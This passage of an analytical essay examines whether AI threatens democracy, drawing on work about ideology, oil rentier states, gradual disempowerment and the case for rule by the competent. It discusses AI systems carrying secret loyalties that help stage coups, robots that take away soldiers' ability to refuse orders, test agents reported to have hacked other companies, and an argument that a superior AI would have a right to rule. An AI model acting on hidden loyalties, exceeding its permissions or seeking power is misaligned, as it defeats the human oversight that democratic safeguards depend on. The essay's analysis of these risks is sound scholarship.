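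Marcuse's theory is also hard to test. He says that most people accept their society because it has shaped what they want, and that they must move from false to true consciousness. Both contented and angry citizens then count as evidence for the theory. He was also less hostile to central control than his reputation suggests. He wrote that if the productive apparatus met everyone's vital needs, centralised control of it would make individual autonomy possible. Someone who expects AI to bring abundance could quote that passage with approval.

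In *Marcuse or Habermas*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg (1996) keeps the more useful part of Marcuse's argument. He argues that efficiency, the ratio of outputs to inputs, is less neutral than it sounds, because somebody has to decide what counts as an output, what counts as waste and whose losses to include. The choice between workable designs is therefore political, as Winner had argued, even when the buyer cites only efficiency.

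Suppose the city can buy either of two fraud detectors. Detector A stops 300 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent and 100 are not. Detector B stops 120, of which 110 are fraudulent and 10 are not. Each fraud caught saves $5,000, and each stopped payment costs $200 to process. A saves the city $940,000 (200 × $5,000 − 300 × $200) and B saves $526,000, so A looks far more efficient. But if each wrongly stopped payment also does $6,000 of harm to a household that loses its rent money, A is worth $340,000 and B $466,000. B is the better choice whenever the harm exceeds $4,600 per household, and no engineer can say whether it does. If the city reports only that A is "more efficient", it presents its answer to a practical question, how much that harm should count, as a technical finding.

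Feenberg concluded that Habermas had conceded too much by treating technology as neutral within its own sphere. Oraldi replies that Habermas can drop the neutrality and keep his general claim that people everywhere share an interest in controlling their surroundings. People may share that interest even though any particular machine also reflects the interests of whoever ordered it. This seems right, and it applies well to AI. Nearly everyone benefits from better predictions, but that shared interest doesn't determine which detector a city should buy.

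Feenberg also answers determinists who point out that capitalist and communist factories ended up looking alike. In *Critical Constructivism*, he argues that the Soviet Union imported Western machines and management methods, and control from above came with them, so the likeness isn't independent evidence that modern industry requires bosses. His remedy is to give the public a say in decisions about technology. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed that their tap water looked and smelled wrong, and a scientist who helped them found lead in it. The residents couldn't have identified the lead by themselves, but the official experts had not raised the alarm. Feenberg grants that the public can also be badly wrong, as the movement against vaccination shows.

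### From pyramids to normal technology

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, applied this charge to AI in *The Myth Of AI*, published on Edge in 2014. Translation software learns from the work of human translators, who are not paid for it, while the owner of the computers profits. Lanier compared saying that the translators are helping "the AI" to telling labourers that they were building pyramids for a god when they were building them for an elite. In 2020 he and the economist Glen Weyl called AI itself an ideology. The writer Evgeny Morozov similarly criticised "solutionism", the habit of treating political disputes as puzzles that software can solve, which is close to what worried Habermas.

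The most influential recent alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything. They reject both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat AI as a separate species with a will of its own.

Their argument relies on the delay between an invention and its effects. Companies have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step takes time and gives somebody a chance to intervene. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better equipment has existed for decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, adds that a breakthrough in capabilities should not weaken anyone's belief in this view, since it never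 depended on AI progress stalling. They also called the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". They want people to treat AI as something that institutions can shape, partly because people who believe this are more likely to shape it.

They have kept to this position. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes a June 2026 piece on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't". In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describes technological determinism as the belief that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles away, and attributes that belief to many AI chief executives.

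Critics have attacked the thesis from both directions. A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that the thesis's central step does not follow, because AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI does not resemble earlier technologies. Audrey Watters, who writes about education and technology, treats the word "normal" as rhetoric in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Her criticism has some merit, since the phrase would make a good slogan for a company that wanted to avoid special regulation, whatever Narayanan and Kapoor intend by it.

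### What senators thought they could do

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for these beliefs among lawmakers. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of one to six lines by theme. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three beliefs, which senators adopted: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it for the sake of American values.

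The most telling passages are about inevitability. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the senators that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, noted that some experts wanted a pause in AI development, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush. In Leach's reading, belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow the technology, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

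That is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Leach provides representative quotations but no counts, and has no comparison group of lawmakers who heard different witnesses. Blumenthal may have known how his colleagues would vote. The industry's dominance is also less clear than Leach suggests. One passage puts industry representatives at ten of sixteen participants, but ten of 21 is slightly under half. Two of the academic witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so senators did hear from people who thought one was possible.

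Leach also sees a contradiction in industry witnesses calling AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stifle it. The two claims are compatible if AI in general is unstoppable but any one country's lead is fragile, which is roughly what Dally was worried about. Still, the combination is convenient for companies, because if a ban would be useless and strict rules would be harmful, only light rules are left.

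Beliefs of this kind can also fade. Three years after Blumenthal spoke, members of the House introduced the Frontier Act, which would give the government the power to halt AI development.

### Is a warning a form of fatalism?

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared texts they chose to represent three camps. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear that AI will kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents those who want to speed AI up. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents scholars who focus on present harms such as surveillance and bias. For each text, Oldenburg and Papyshev examined what future it describes, who would win or lose, what role science would play, and how much power people would keep.

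Researchers found determinism in the positions of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments halt development. Andreessen expects markets to bring prosperity and treats regulation as an obstacle. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities organise against it.

The charge of fatalism is weak because MIRI's and DAIR's forecasts are conditional on what people do. A doctor who says that a patient will die without surgery is not a fatalist, and people who write a manifesto for an "off switch" must think that someone can press it. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a stronger point when they complain that each camp recognises only one way out. But one text per camp is thin evidence about large groups whose members often disagree, and they acknowledge that they can't show how such ideas reach policymakers.

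To call a belief an ideology is to say that it makes an arrangement look unavoidable and that the arrangement serves somebody. This fits fairly well for people who welcome the outcome. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and the Mechanize founders hope to earn money from the automation they call inevitable. It doesn't fit people who warn of the outcome in order to prevent it, because they say it is avoidable. Harari, for example, worried that democracy might become obsolete, but he also proposed ways to save it.

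Even so, warnings about AI can serve commercial interests. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) argues that AI's boosters and its "doomers" are less distinct than they look, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power and treat technical progress as practically a law of nature. Fear of AI can help sell it, and, as opponents of Amodei's plan say, strict rules can protect the companies that already lead.

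But self-interest explains some of the warnings badly, because people don't usually promote a company by quitting it. Jacob Coxon set off the autumn 2026 debate by resigning from Anthropic and accusing it of gambling with people's lives. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Prospect answers that the industry has come to believe its own myth. That may be true, but then sincere and cynical warnings both confirm the theory, so it has the same problem as Marcuse's.

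The charge of ideology fits best when the people warning about AI are also building it. Their usual defence is that AI will come anyway, so careful people should build it. Leach finds a version of this in the testimony of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who contrasted releasing AI gradually with building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once". Not building it didn't come up as an option. The argument could still be correct, but it depends on the claim that AI will come anyway, which is the claim its proponents have the strongest motive to believe.

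### When a self-interested forecast is true

A claim can serve someone's interests and still be true. For example, people who sell smoke alarms are right that houses burn down. But self-interest does affect how much a person's claim should count as evidence.

Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain kind of automation is unstoppable, and then a company that sells it says it is. If the company would be 90 percent likely to say this whether or not it was true, the statement is not evidence either way, and the citizen should stay at 30 percent. If the company would be 90 percent likely to say it when it was true and 60 percent likely when it was false, the citizen should move to about 39 percent (0.27 ÷ 0.69). The company's greed is not a reason to drop below 30 percent in either case. Critics who treat exposing a motive as a refutation make this mistake, and it leaves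 them unprepared if the forecast turns out to be right.

The companies' record on dates does justify some skepticism about their timelines. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three forecasts for 2025: Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Altman expected fully autonomous AI workers, and Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of all code by the end of the year. None of this had happened by mid-January 2026. By the end of 2026, though, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei's forecast looks reasonable but early.

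### Forecasts that help themselves along

A forecast about human behaviour can also change that behaviour. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money.

A law that limits AI is more like the bank. Suppose a bill passes if 51 of 100 senators work for it. All of them want it to pass, but each will work for it only if it seems to have at least a one-in-five chance. If experts convince them that the chance is one in twenty, nobody works for the bill and it fails. If experts convince them that the chance is even, all 100 work for it and it passes. Only the forecast differs between the two cases, yet the experts seem to have been right both times. Leach's study points towards this mechanism, whether or not it operated in 2023.

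Investment can have a similar effect. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a comparison of national AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four presented AI as inevitable. A government that has invested on that basis needs returns, so it has a reason to get its own offices to use the technology.

In the interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk mentions the argument that AI systems learn from science fiction in their training data and could pick up plots about taking over the world. If so, people who write stories about AI rebellions, and perhaps those who write serious warnings, are adding slightly to the risk of a takeover.

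Belief in a forecast can determine whether a parliament tries to pass a law, and it can attract investment, but it can't make software work, as the missed forecasts for 2025 show. Belief can also keep a forecast from coming true. If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning has succeeded, but it will look like a false alarm. So we can't judge people who give warnings only by whether their forecasts come true.

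### Have the critics underestimated AI?

Some critics have clearly underestimated AI. Leach writes that AI models copy and predict but don't learn, and agrees with the linguist Emily Bender that the technology will never live up to its promises. But AI models can finish new software tasks that take a skilled person days, which a program that only copied could hardly do. Bender (2026) argues more persuasively that grouping chess programs, transcription tools and text generators under the single name "AI" is part of the marketing pitch. A chatbot's ability to program doesn't make the software that scores housing benefit claims trustworthy.

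The ideology critique doesn't depend on a low estimate of AI's abilities. If AI were useless, handing decisions to it would be a mistake that governments would eventually notice. The more capable it is, the more it matters who sets its goals. Jerry Kaplan, the AI expert whom Mounk interviewed, has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, yet he calls the risk that it will wipe out humanity "made-up". Narayanan also separates ability from control in his conversation with Ezra Klein, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

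Narayanan and Kapoor did make some testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters most for democracy, because an AI system that could reliably persuade voters to act against their own interests could gain political control without abolishing elections.

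Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other claims look weaker than they did in 2025. They wrote that the benefits and risks of AI appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that keeping AI systems under control did not seem particularly hard. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing hacked other companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but Anthropic now has rules about how soon a new model may work on its successor.

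Their main argument still holds, because a test that leaks is the fault of the people who built it, and people can build better ones. But the argument assumes that the slow human steps between an invention and its effects will remain. Governments can remove those steps by dismissing staff or dropping the right of appeal, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the danger of doing so gradually.

In 1968 Habermas described a related weakness among the poorest groups in rich countries. They could not enforce their claims by withdrawing their cooperation, he said, because the economy did not depend on their labour. They could only appeal to others or riot. He concluded that their protests could not transform the system, partly because such groups would never make up most of the population. If machines came to do most of the work, however, most people would be in that position.

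## Would governments still answer to citizens whose work and service they no longer needed?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that if almost everyone had as little leverage as the poor people Habermas described, governments would slowly stop serving their citizens, even without anyone planning it.

### What a state gets from its people

Besides the soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers on von Knebel's list, governments need police officers and people to staff ministries and courts. They also need most people to obey most laws without constant supervision. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, these needs keep states roughly in line with what people want, and may do so more than elections do. Dictators have these needs too, including the need for people to staff the secret police.

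AI could remove these needs while strengthening the state. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and the government loses a reason to pay for schools and universities. Machines could do the work of soldiers and police officers, watch far more people than any police force can, and help officials break up a protest before it grows.

A strike shows how much leverage people could lose. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages, and 30 percent of workers, earning average wages, go on strike. While the strike lasts, the government loses 24 percent of its revenue (0.8 × 0.3), which few governments could bear for long. If taxes on wages supply only 10 percent of revenue, the same strike reduces revenue by only 3 percent.

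A strike can do more than reduce revenue, however. A few hundred engineers who keep the power stations running could do more damage than a million office workers, so the last people whose jobs resist automation might have a great deal of leverage. If five AI companies supply the other 90 percent of revenue in equal parts, each pays 18 percent of the state's income, and any one of them could threaten to leave the country, which would cost the state six times as much revenue as the strike. The government in this example still depends on a few companies, and perhaps on some essential workers, but no longer on most of its citizens.

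Luke Drago, who wrote the reply to the founders of Mechanize, makes a similar argument with Rudolf Laine in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). It starts from the claim that powerful organisations look after people because they benefit from doing so. A state that builds a school gets taxpayers, and a software company that serves free meals keeps engineers who might otherwise leave. If AI does the same work for less, that benefit disappears. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would gain little by paying for the school.

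Drago and Laine also suggest that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when ordinary countries begin to rely on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

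*Gradual Disempowerment* gives too narrow an account of why states invest in people. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work it cites, found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars, largely to teach obedience. Such a government might keep its schools open for that purpose even after it stopped needing skilled workers.

Being needed doesn't by itself give people power. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had no vote and whom the law treated as property. People gain power when others need something from them and they are free to withhold it. The argument that AI threatens democracy also requires that governments rarely stay responsive to people they don't need, and the best evidence on that comes from countries with oil.

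### What oil money did to democracy

A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether such income keeps countries undemocratic, using yearly data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. He proposed that oil lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, that it pays for police and soldiers, and that growth from oil doesn't bring the education and new kinds of work that usually promote democracy.

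An association like this could mislead, because something in a country's past might have produced both its reliance on oil and its dictatorship. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. The study found no such tendency. Among 53 countries that relied on these resources, more resources went with less democracy in eight and with more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in 26.

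Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and criticised them for comparing oil countries with their own past but not with countries that had no oil. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became much more so, and Haber and Menaldo's comparison missed that difference.

The other problem was that the data covered many years in which oil could not have had this effect. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. One study that Andersen and Ross cite estimates that governments' share rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974, as they took over the oil fields. Before then, most oil countries were not rentier states in the relevant sense.

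Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted as oil producers only countries producing at least $500 worth of oil per person, the gap was fivefold.

The effect looks smaller in Andersen and Ross's full statistical model, which controls for income, population, civil war and the spread of democracy among neighbours. If oil's influence changed in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. If it changed in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. The estimate changes a lot when the date moves by four years, which is awkward for the theory. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because the model averages dictatorships and democracies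 together, and other studies had found that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on democracies.

Later work supports Andersen and Ross on the main point. Lall (2017) used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data and found that oil did hold back democracy, but only after the wave of nationalisations. But Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that scholars may be further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without. Six of the eleven countries that Andersen and Ross track as steady producers since 1960 lie on the Persian Gulf, so some of the pattern may come from the history of one region. Still, Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, accept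 that there is substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the intelligence curse. Revenue that does not come from citizens helps dictators stay in power but has not, on average, brought down democracies. A dictatorship that moves to AI revenue would probably become harder to change. The record is fairly reassuring for existing democracies, although there are bad cases such as Venezuela, once among the steadiest democracies in Latin America.

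Oil states also show that a government can be generous to people without giving them power. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers had more reason to fear a revolt, so they bought off their people with public services.

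Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI. A ruler who gives people clinics out of fear can take them away when the fear passes, and a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have much less to fear. This is plausible, and it makes Oman a worrying example rather than a reassuring one. Even if they are wrong, Omanis got hospitals but no way to remove the sultan.

### The Norwegian exception

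Norway is the usual counterexample. It has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and that few states are so fortunate. They add that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

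Much of this reply supports the other side. The argument is meant to show that AI threatens existing democracies, and many of the countries likely to automate first have had elections and working courts for generations. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, studied how finding oil affected democracy. As Drago and Laine themselves report, most countries became less democratic, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Guyana is a newer test. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that its enormous recent discoveries have not transformed its politics in the way the curse predicts, though the boom is still young.

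Norway is a weaker guide to a fully automated economy. About 70 percent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work, staff its offices and serve in its army. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that bypasses its citizens, but there is no example of a country whose government needed almost nothing from them. Oil also runs out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and employ its people. Drago and Laine point out that a government funded by AI would have no such reason.

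### Soldiers and votes

The argument's other historical premise, which von Knebel also relied on, is that rulers who need soldiers have to share power. *Gradual Disempowerment* takes it from the sociologist Charles Tilly, and Drago and Laine extend it to the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth then spread more widely. But the Assyrian kings equipped large armies with iron and remained absolute monarchs, so needing many soldiers is not enough to make a ruler share power.

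In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, with Massimiliano Onorato, compiled data on the size of thirteen great powers' armed forces between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. Governments have therefore already lost much of their need for soldiers once.

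Scheve and Stasavage's *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) looked at what people gained while governments needed their work and service. It used inheritance tax data from 1816 to 2000 to compare countries that mobilised for mass war, or extended the vote, with countries that did not over the same years. Mass mobilisation was followed by much heavier taxes on inherited wealth, but extending the vote made little difference. The top income tax rate in the United States also rose, from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918, after the country had drafted millions of men.

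This finding weakens the case that the vote is protection enough. When the state needed ordinary people to fight, they got it to tax the rich more, and having the vote seems to have helped them much less. But the study is about taxes, so it doesn't show that governments extend the vote because they need soldiers.

The historical evidence that military service wins people the vote is mixed. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women over thirty in 1918, after two years of conscription. But it had already extended the vote to about 60 percent of men by 1884, when it had a volunteer army. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without serving as soldiers. Prussia conscripted men for most of the nineteenth century, but from 1849 it gave more weight to the votes of those who paid more tax.

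The end of conscription is relevant to AI because it shows whether governments take back the vote once they no longer need most citizens as soldiers. Britain ended conscription in 1960, the United States in 1973 and France in 2001, and none of them responded by taking away the vote. Top tax rates have fallen a long way in Britain and the United States since the 1970s. This fits Scheve and Stasavage's finding that mass mobilization for war led governments to tax the rich more heavily, though governments also had other reasons to cut those rates. The end of the draft may therefore have weakened people's claims on the rich without taking away their political rights. But governments still needed these people as workers and taxpayers, and AI might end that need as well.

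### People who can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought, that soldiers' ability to refuse orders has been one of the main limits on power throughout history, and that AI could remove this limit. They consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

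One example is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973. President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out the order. The resignations alerted the country, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Nixon resigned ten months later. If software had handled the dismissal, nobody would have had to resign, and the public might have learned much less about it.

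An illegal order is more likely to meet a refusal when it needs the cooperation of many people who decide independently. Suppose it needs ten officers, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). If the order instead goes to ten thousand robots running copies of the same AI model, and the model has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal is still 10 percent because the copies would all reach the same decision.

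The same reasoning can work in favour of democracy. If engineers could build a model that refused illegal orders 99 percent of the time, ten thousand copies would be a far better safeguard than ten officers. The safeguard would then depend on who writes the model's rules and whether anyone else can check them. Davidson and colleagues describe a plausible failure. During a crisis with a rival country, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. AI systems may also be easier to fool than officers, because operators can control what the systems know about recent events.

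Davidson and colleagues also worry about hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could have one generation of AI systems secretly build loyalty to that person into the next, and systems with this loyalty could eventually run parts of the government and the army. Taking control might not require a large force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. A small group with sole use of the best AI could also use its advice on strategy and propaganda to weaken a democracy by more ordinary means.

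Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup of this kind requires someone who wants to seize power, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how common such people are. It also requires robots that can do what soldiers do. The researchers cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and could cost less than $1 with mass production, but they acknowledge that robots would need major advances to match people at all tasks.

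Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no one person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Having several suppliers gives limited protection. If three independent models each had a 10 percent chance of refusing to help with a coup, the chance of at least one refusal would be only 27 percent. The limit on what any one person may command is more valuable, because a plotter would have to persuade other people. The researchers also want developers to train AI systems to obey the law, and outside auditors to check the systems for hidden loyalties. They concede that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, though probably not all of them quietly. Politicians have a selfish reason to agree to the safeguards early, since none can be sure who will hold power later.

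### What might protect people the state doesn't need

Democracies already support many people who do no paid work. Pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of rich countries, even though most pensioners will never work again, and politicians who try to cut them usually regret it. Voters also back support for people too disabled to work. This is a problem for the claim that governments look after people only in return for their work or service.

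But pensioners are a minority who paid into the system, and younger workers expect to join them. People with jobs, many of whom have parents on a pension, provide most of the money. If nearly everyone lived on state payments, recipients would be the vast majority of voters, which should make the payments safer. The payments would still depend on whether AI companies, and the officials who controlled those companies, obeyed a vote they could ignore without serious consequences. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that redistribution would also give the government economic power over the people it paid.

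A constitution can forbid a government to cancel elections or abolish the vote. That protection depends on judges, police officers and officials acting on the constitution when a president does not, and AI might remove their ability to refuse orders. This is a reason to keep people in those jobs even where machines would be cheaper. A legislature could require human judges and human commanders of police and army units, just as many countries already require juries.

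Drago and Laine want people to own the means of producing wealth in an AI economy instead of relying on gifts from the state. In the short run, they favour tools that make workers more productive over systems that replace them. In the longer run, they imagine AI agents that each work for one person and draw on that person's knowledge and taste. The person would earn the income and pay tax on it, so the state would still depend on its citizens. The idea is attractive, and it is also close to what Drago's company sells.

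Owning AI agents might not protect citizens, because the agents might not need their owners. If an agent does as well without its owner's judgment, the owner is just a shareholder, and a state that wanted the income could take it as easily as it could cancel a pension. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the argument that owning capital doesn't secure power during rapid growth. Britain's landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution rich but lost power to manufacturers. Shares spread across millions of voters would be harder to seize than a single state fund, though, because each owner would have a definite loss to complain about.

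Drago and Laine also counted on having time. In April 2025 they wrote that, on current trends, AI would need almost seven years before it could reliably finish tasks that take a person a month. They relied on METR's older estimate that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. The current pace is nearly twice as fast, which cuts their estimate to less than four years if reliability keeps pace. They also expected vague tasks that depend on context to take longer, which may still give people some time.

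Several economists and lawyers have proposed taxing automation, so that companies do not replace workers merely because machines are taxed less. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favour a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that companies bill by. With a 10 percent tax, a company would owe the government ten cents for every dollar it charged a customer. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries with no AI industry would get revenue too.

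Such a tax is hard to enforce because only the company running a model sees everything the model does, and it can misreport the number of tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers, which rent out the computers, check the counts from outside. If that failed, the provider would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system itself. How to enforce the tax on companies that run models on their own machines remains unsolved.

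The proposal has a larger gap, because it would tax only final customers and exempt businesses that use AI to make something else. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who earned $50,000, and paid 30 percent of it in tax, with $10,000 worth of tokens. The state loses $15,000. If the firm keeps the $40,000 it saves and pays 25 percent tax on that profit, the state gets $10,000 back. Recovering the other $5,000 would take a token tax of 50 percent, which the firm could not deduct from its profits. Under the exemption, the firm would pay no token tax. Irwin and colleagues exempt businesses to avoid discouraging investment, but the exemption also covers much of the automation that worries them.

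Even a tax that raised enough money would make the state depend on AI for revenue, which is the condition Drago and Laine warn about. It would keep hospitals open without giving patients any more say over them. A tax that also covered businesses might give people more leverage, because it would make workers relatively cheaper and keep more of them in jobs. It would also slow growth, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that such measures would be only stopgaps, since companies would look for ways around them and countries that refused to join could pull ahead.

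Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to. The same reasoning applies to rules requiring human officers and limiting who commands military AI, because workers, taxpayers and soldiers can still press a government to adopt them. The argument is weaker for benefits that a later government could cancel by a simple vote. Those benefits need safeguards that make them hard to cancel, such as direct ownership of shares or courts whose orders the police will still carry out.

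## If AI made better decisions than people, would it have the right to rule?

Even if citizens kept all the leverage they have now, someone could still argue that AI ought to govern because it would govern better. Philosophers have debated the human version of this argument for more than two thousand years.

### The case for rule by the competent

In the *Republic*, Plato imagined a ship whose owner is strong but a little deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors fight over who should steer, although none of them has learned navigation, and they dismiss the one real navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato thought democracies treated wise people much the same way. He wanted philosophers to rule after decades of training, and to own no land or gold so that they would have no private reason to rule badly.

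Dahl called this idea guardianship and considered it fairly in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) before rejecting it. Its defenders rightly point out that democrats already accept some test of competence, since no democracy lets small children vote. The dispute is then about how much competence government requires and who has it. Dahl answered that guardians would need to know what is right, want to do it and know how to achieve it, and that nobody had found a group of people who reliably had all three.

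Some of that answer is about human weakness, so it may not cover AI. As Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a superintelligent system might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human ruler could have. It would also have no use for land or gold. The argument for AI rule then goes like this:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever people happen to think of them.
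2. An AI system can identify the better decisions more reliably than any person, parliament or electorate.
3. Once it has power, the system will make those decisions.
4. Whoever will make the best decisions has the right to decide for everyone.

If all of this is true, the AI system has the right to rule. Applied to people, this conclusion is epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Many democrats have resisted it by denying that political questions have true answers, as Lippert-Rasmussen notes in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012). But a person who thinks no political decision is better than another can't object that abolishing elections would be a bad decision.

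### What a perfect forecast leaves open

Suppose an epidemic is spreading, and an AI system correctly forecasts that closing the schools would save 1,000 lives but make 200,000 children each lose half a year of schooling. That is 100,000 pupil-years in total, or 100 for each life saved. Everyone believes the forecast. Someone who would give up 150 pupil-years to save a life should support the closure, and someone who would give up only 60 should oppose it. They disagree about how much schooling to give up to save a life, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't settle that.

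Better forecasting can greatly reduce the disagreement, though. Suppose the system finds that ventilating the classrooms would save 900 lives and lose only 10,000 pupil-years of schooling. Closing the schools instead would save 100 more lives but lose 90,000 more pupil-years, or 900 for each extra life. Hardly anyone would give up that much schooling to save one life, so people who disagreed before can now agree on ventilation. This is the strongest argument for giving AI a large role in government, and it doesn't require AI to rule.

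Dahl saw a similar gap between knowledge and choice where a policy is risky. The figure of 1,000 lives might be an average of a 90 percent chance that closing the schools saves nobody and a 10 percent chance that it saves 10,000. Two governments that agree on those odds could reasonably decide differently, since one may be more willing to gamble with children's schooling. Innerarity (2023) observes that people who fear government by algorithm and people who hope for it tend to share the assumption that only better data or more powerful computers are missing. Better data and more powerful computers would not determine how cautious a government should be.

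A defender of AI rule can reply that AI might know about values too. Current models can construct moral arguments, and if there are moral truths, a later model might discover that a life is worth exactly 130 pupil-years. People could check an AI system's forecast of deaths by counting them, but no count would show that 130 was right and 90 was wrong. The system could therefore earn a reputation for forecasting that would persuade its opponents, but it would be much harder for it to earn one for judging values.

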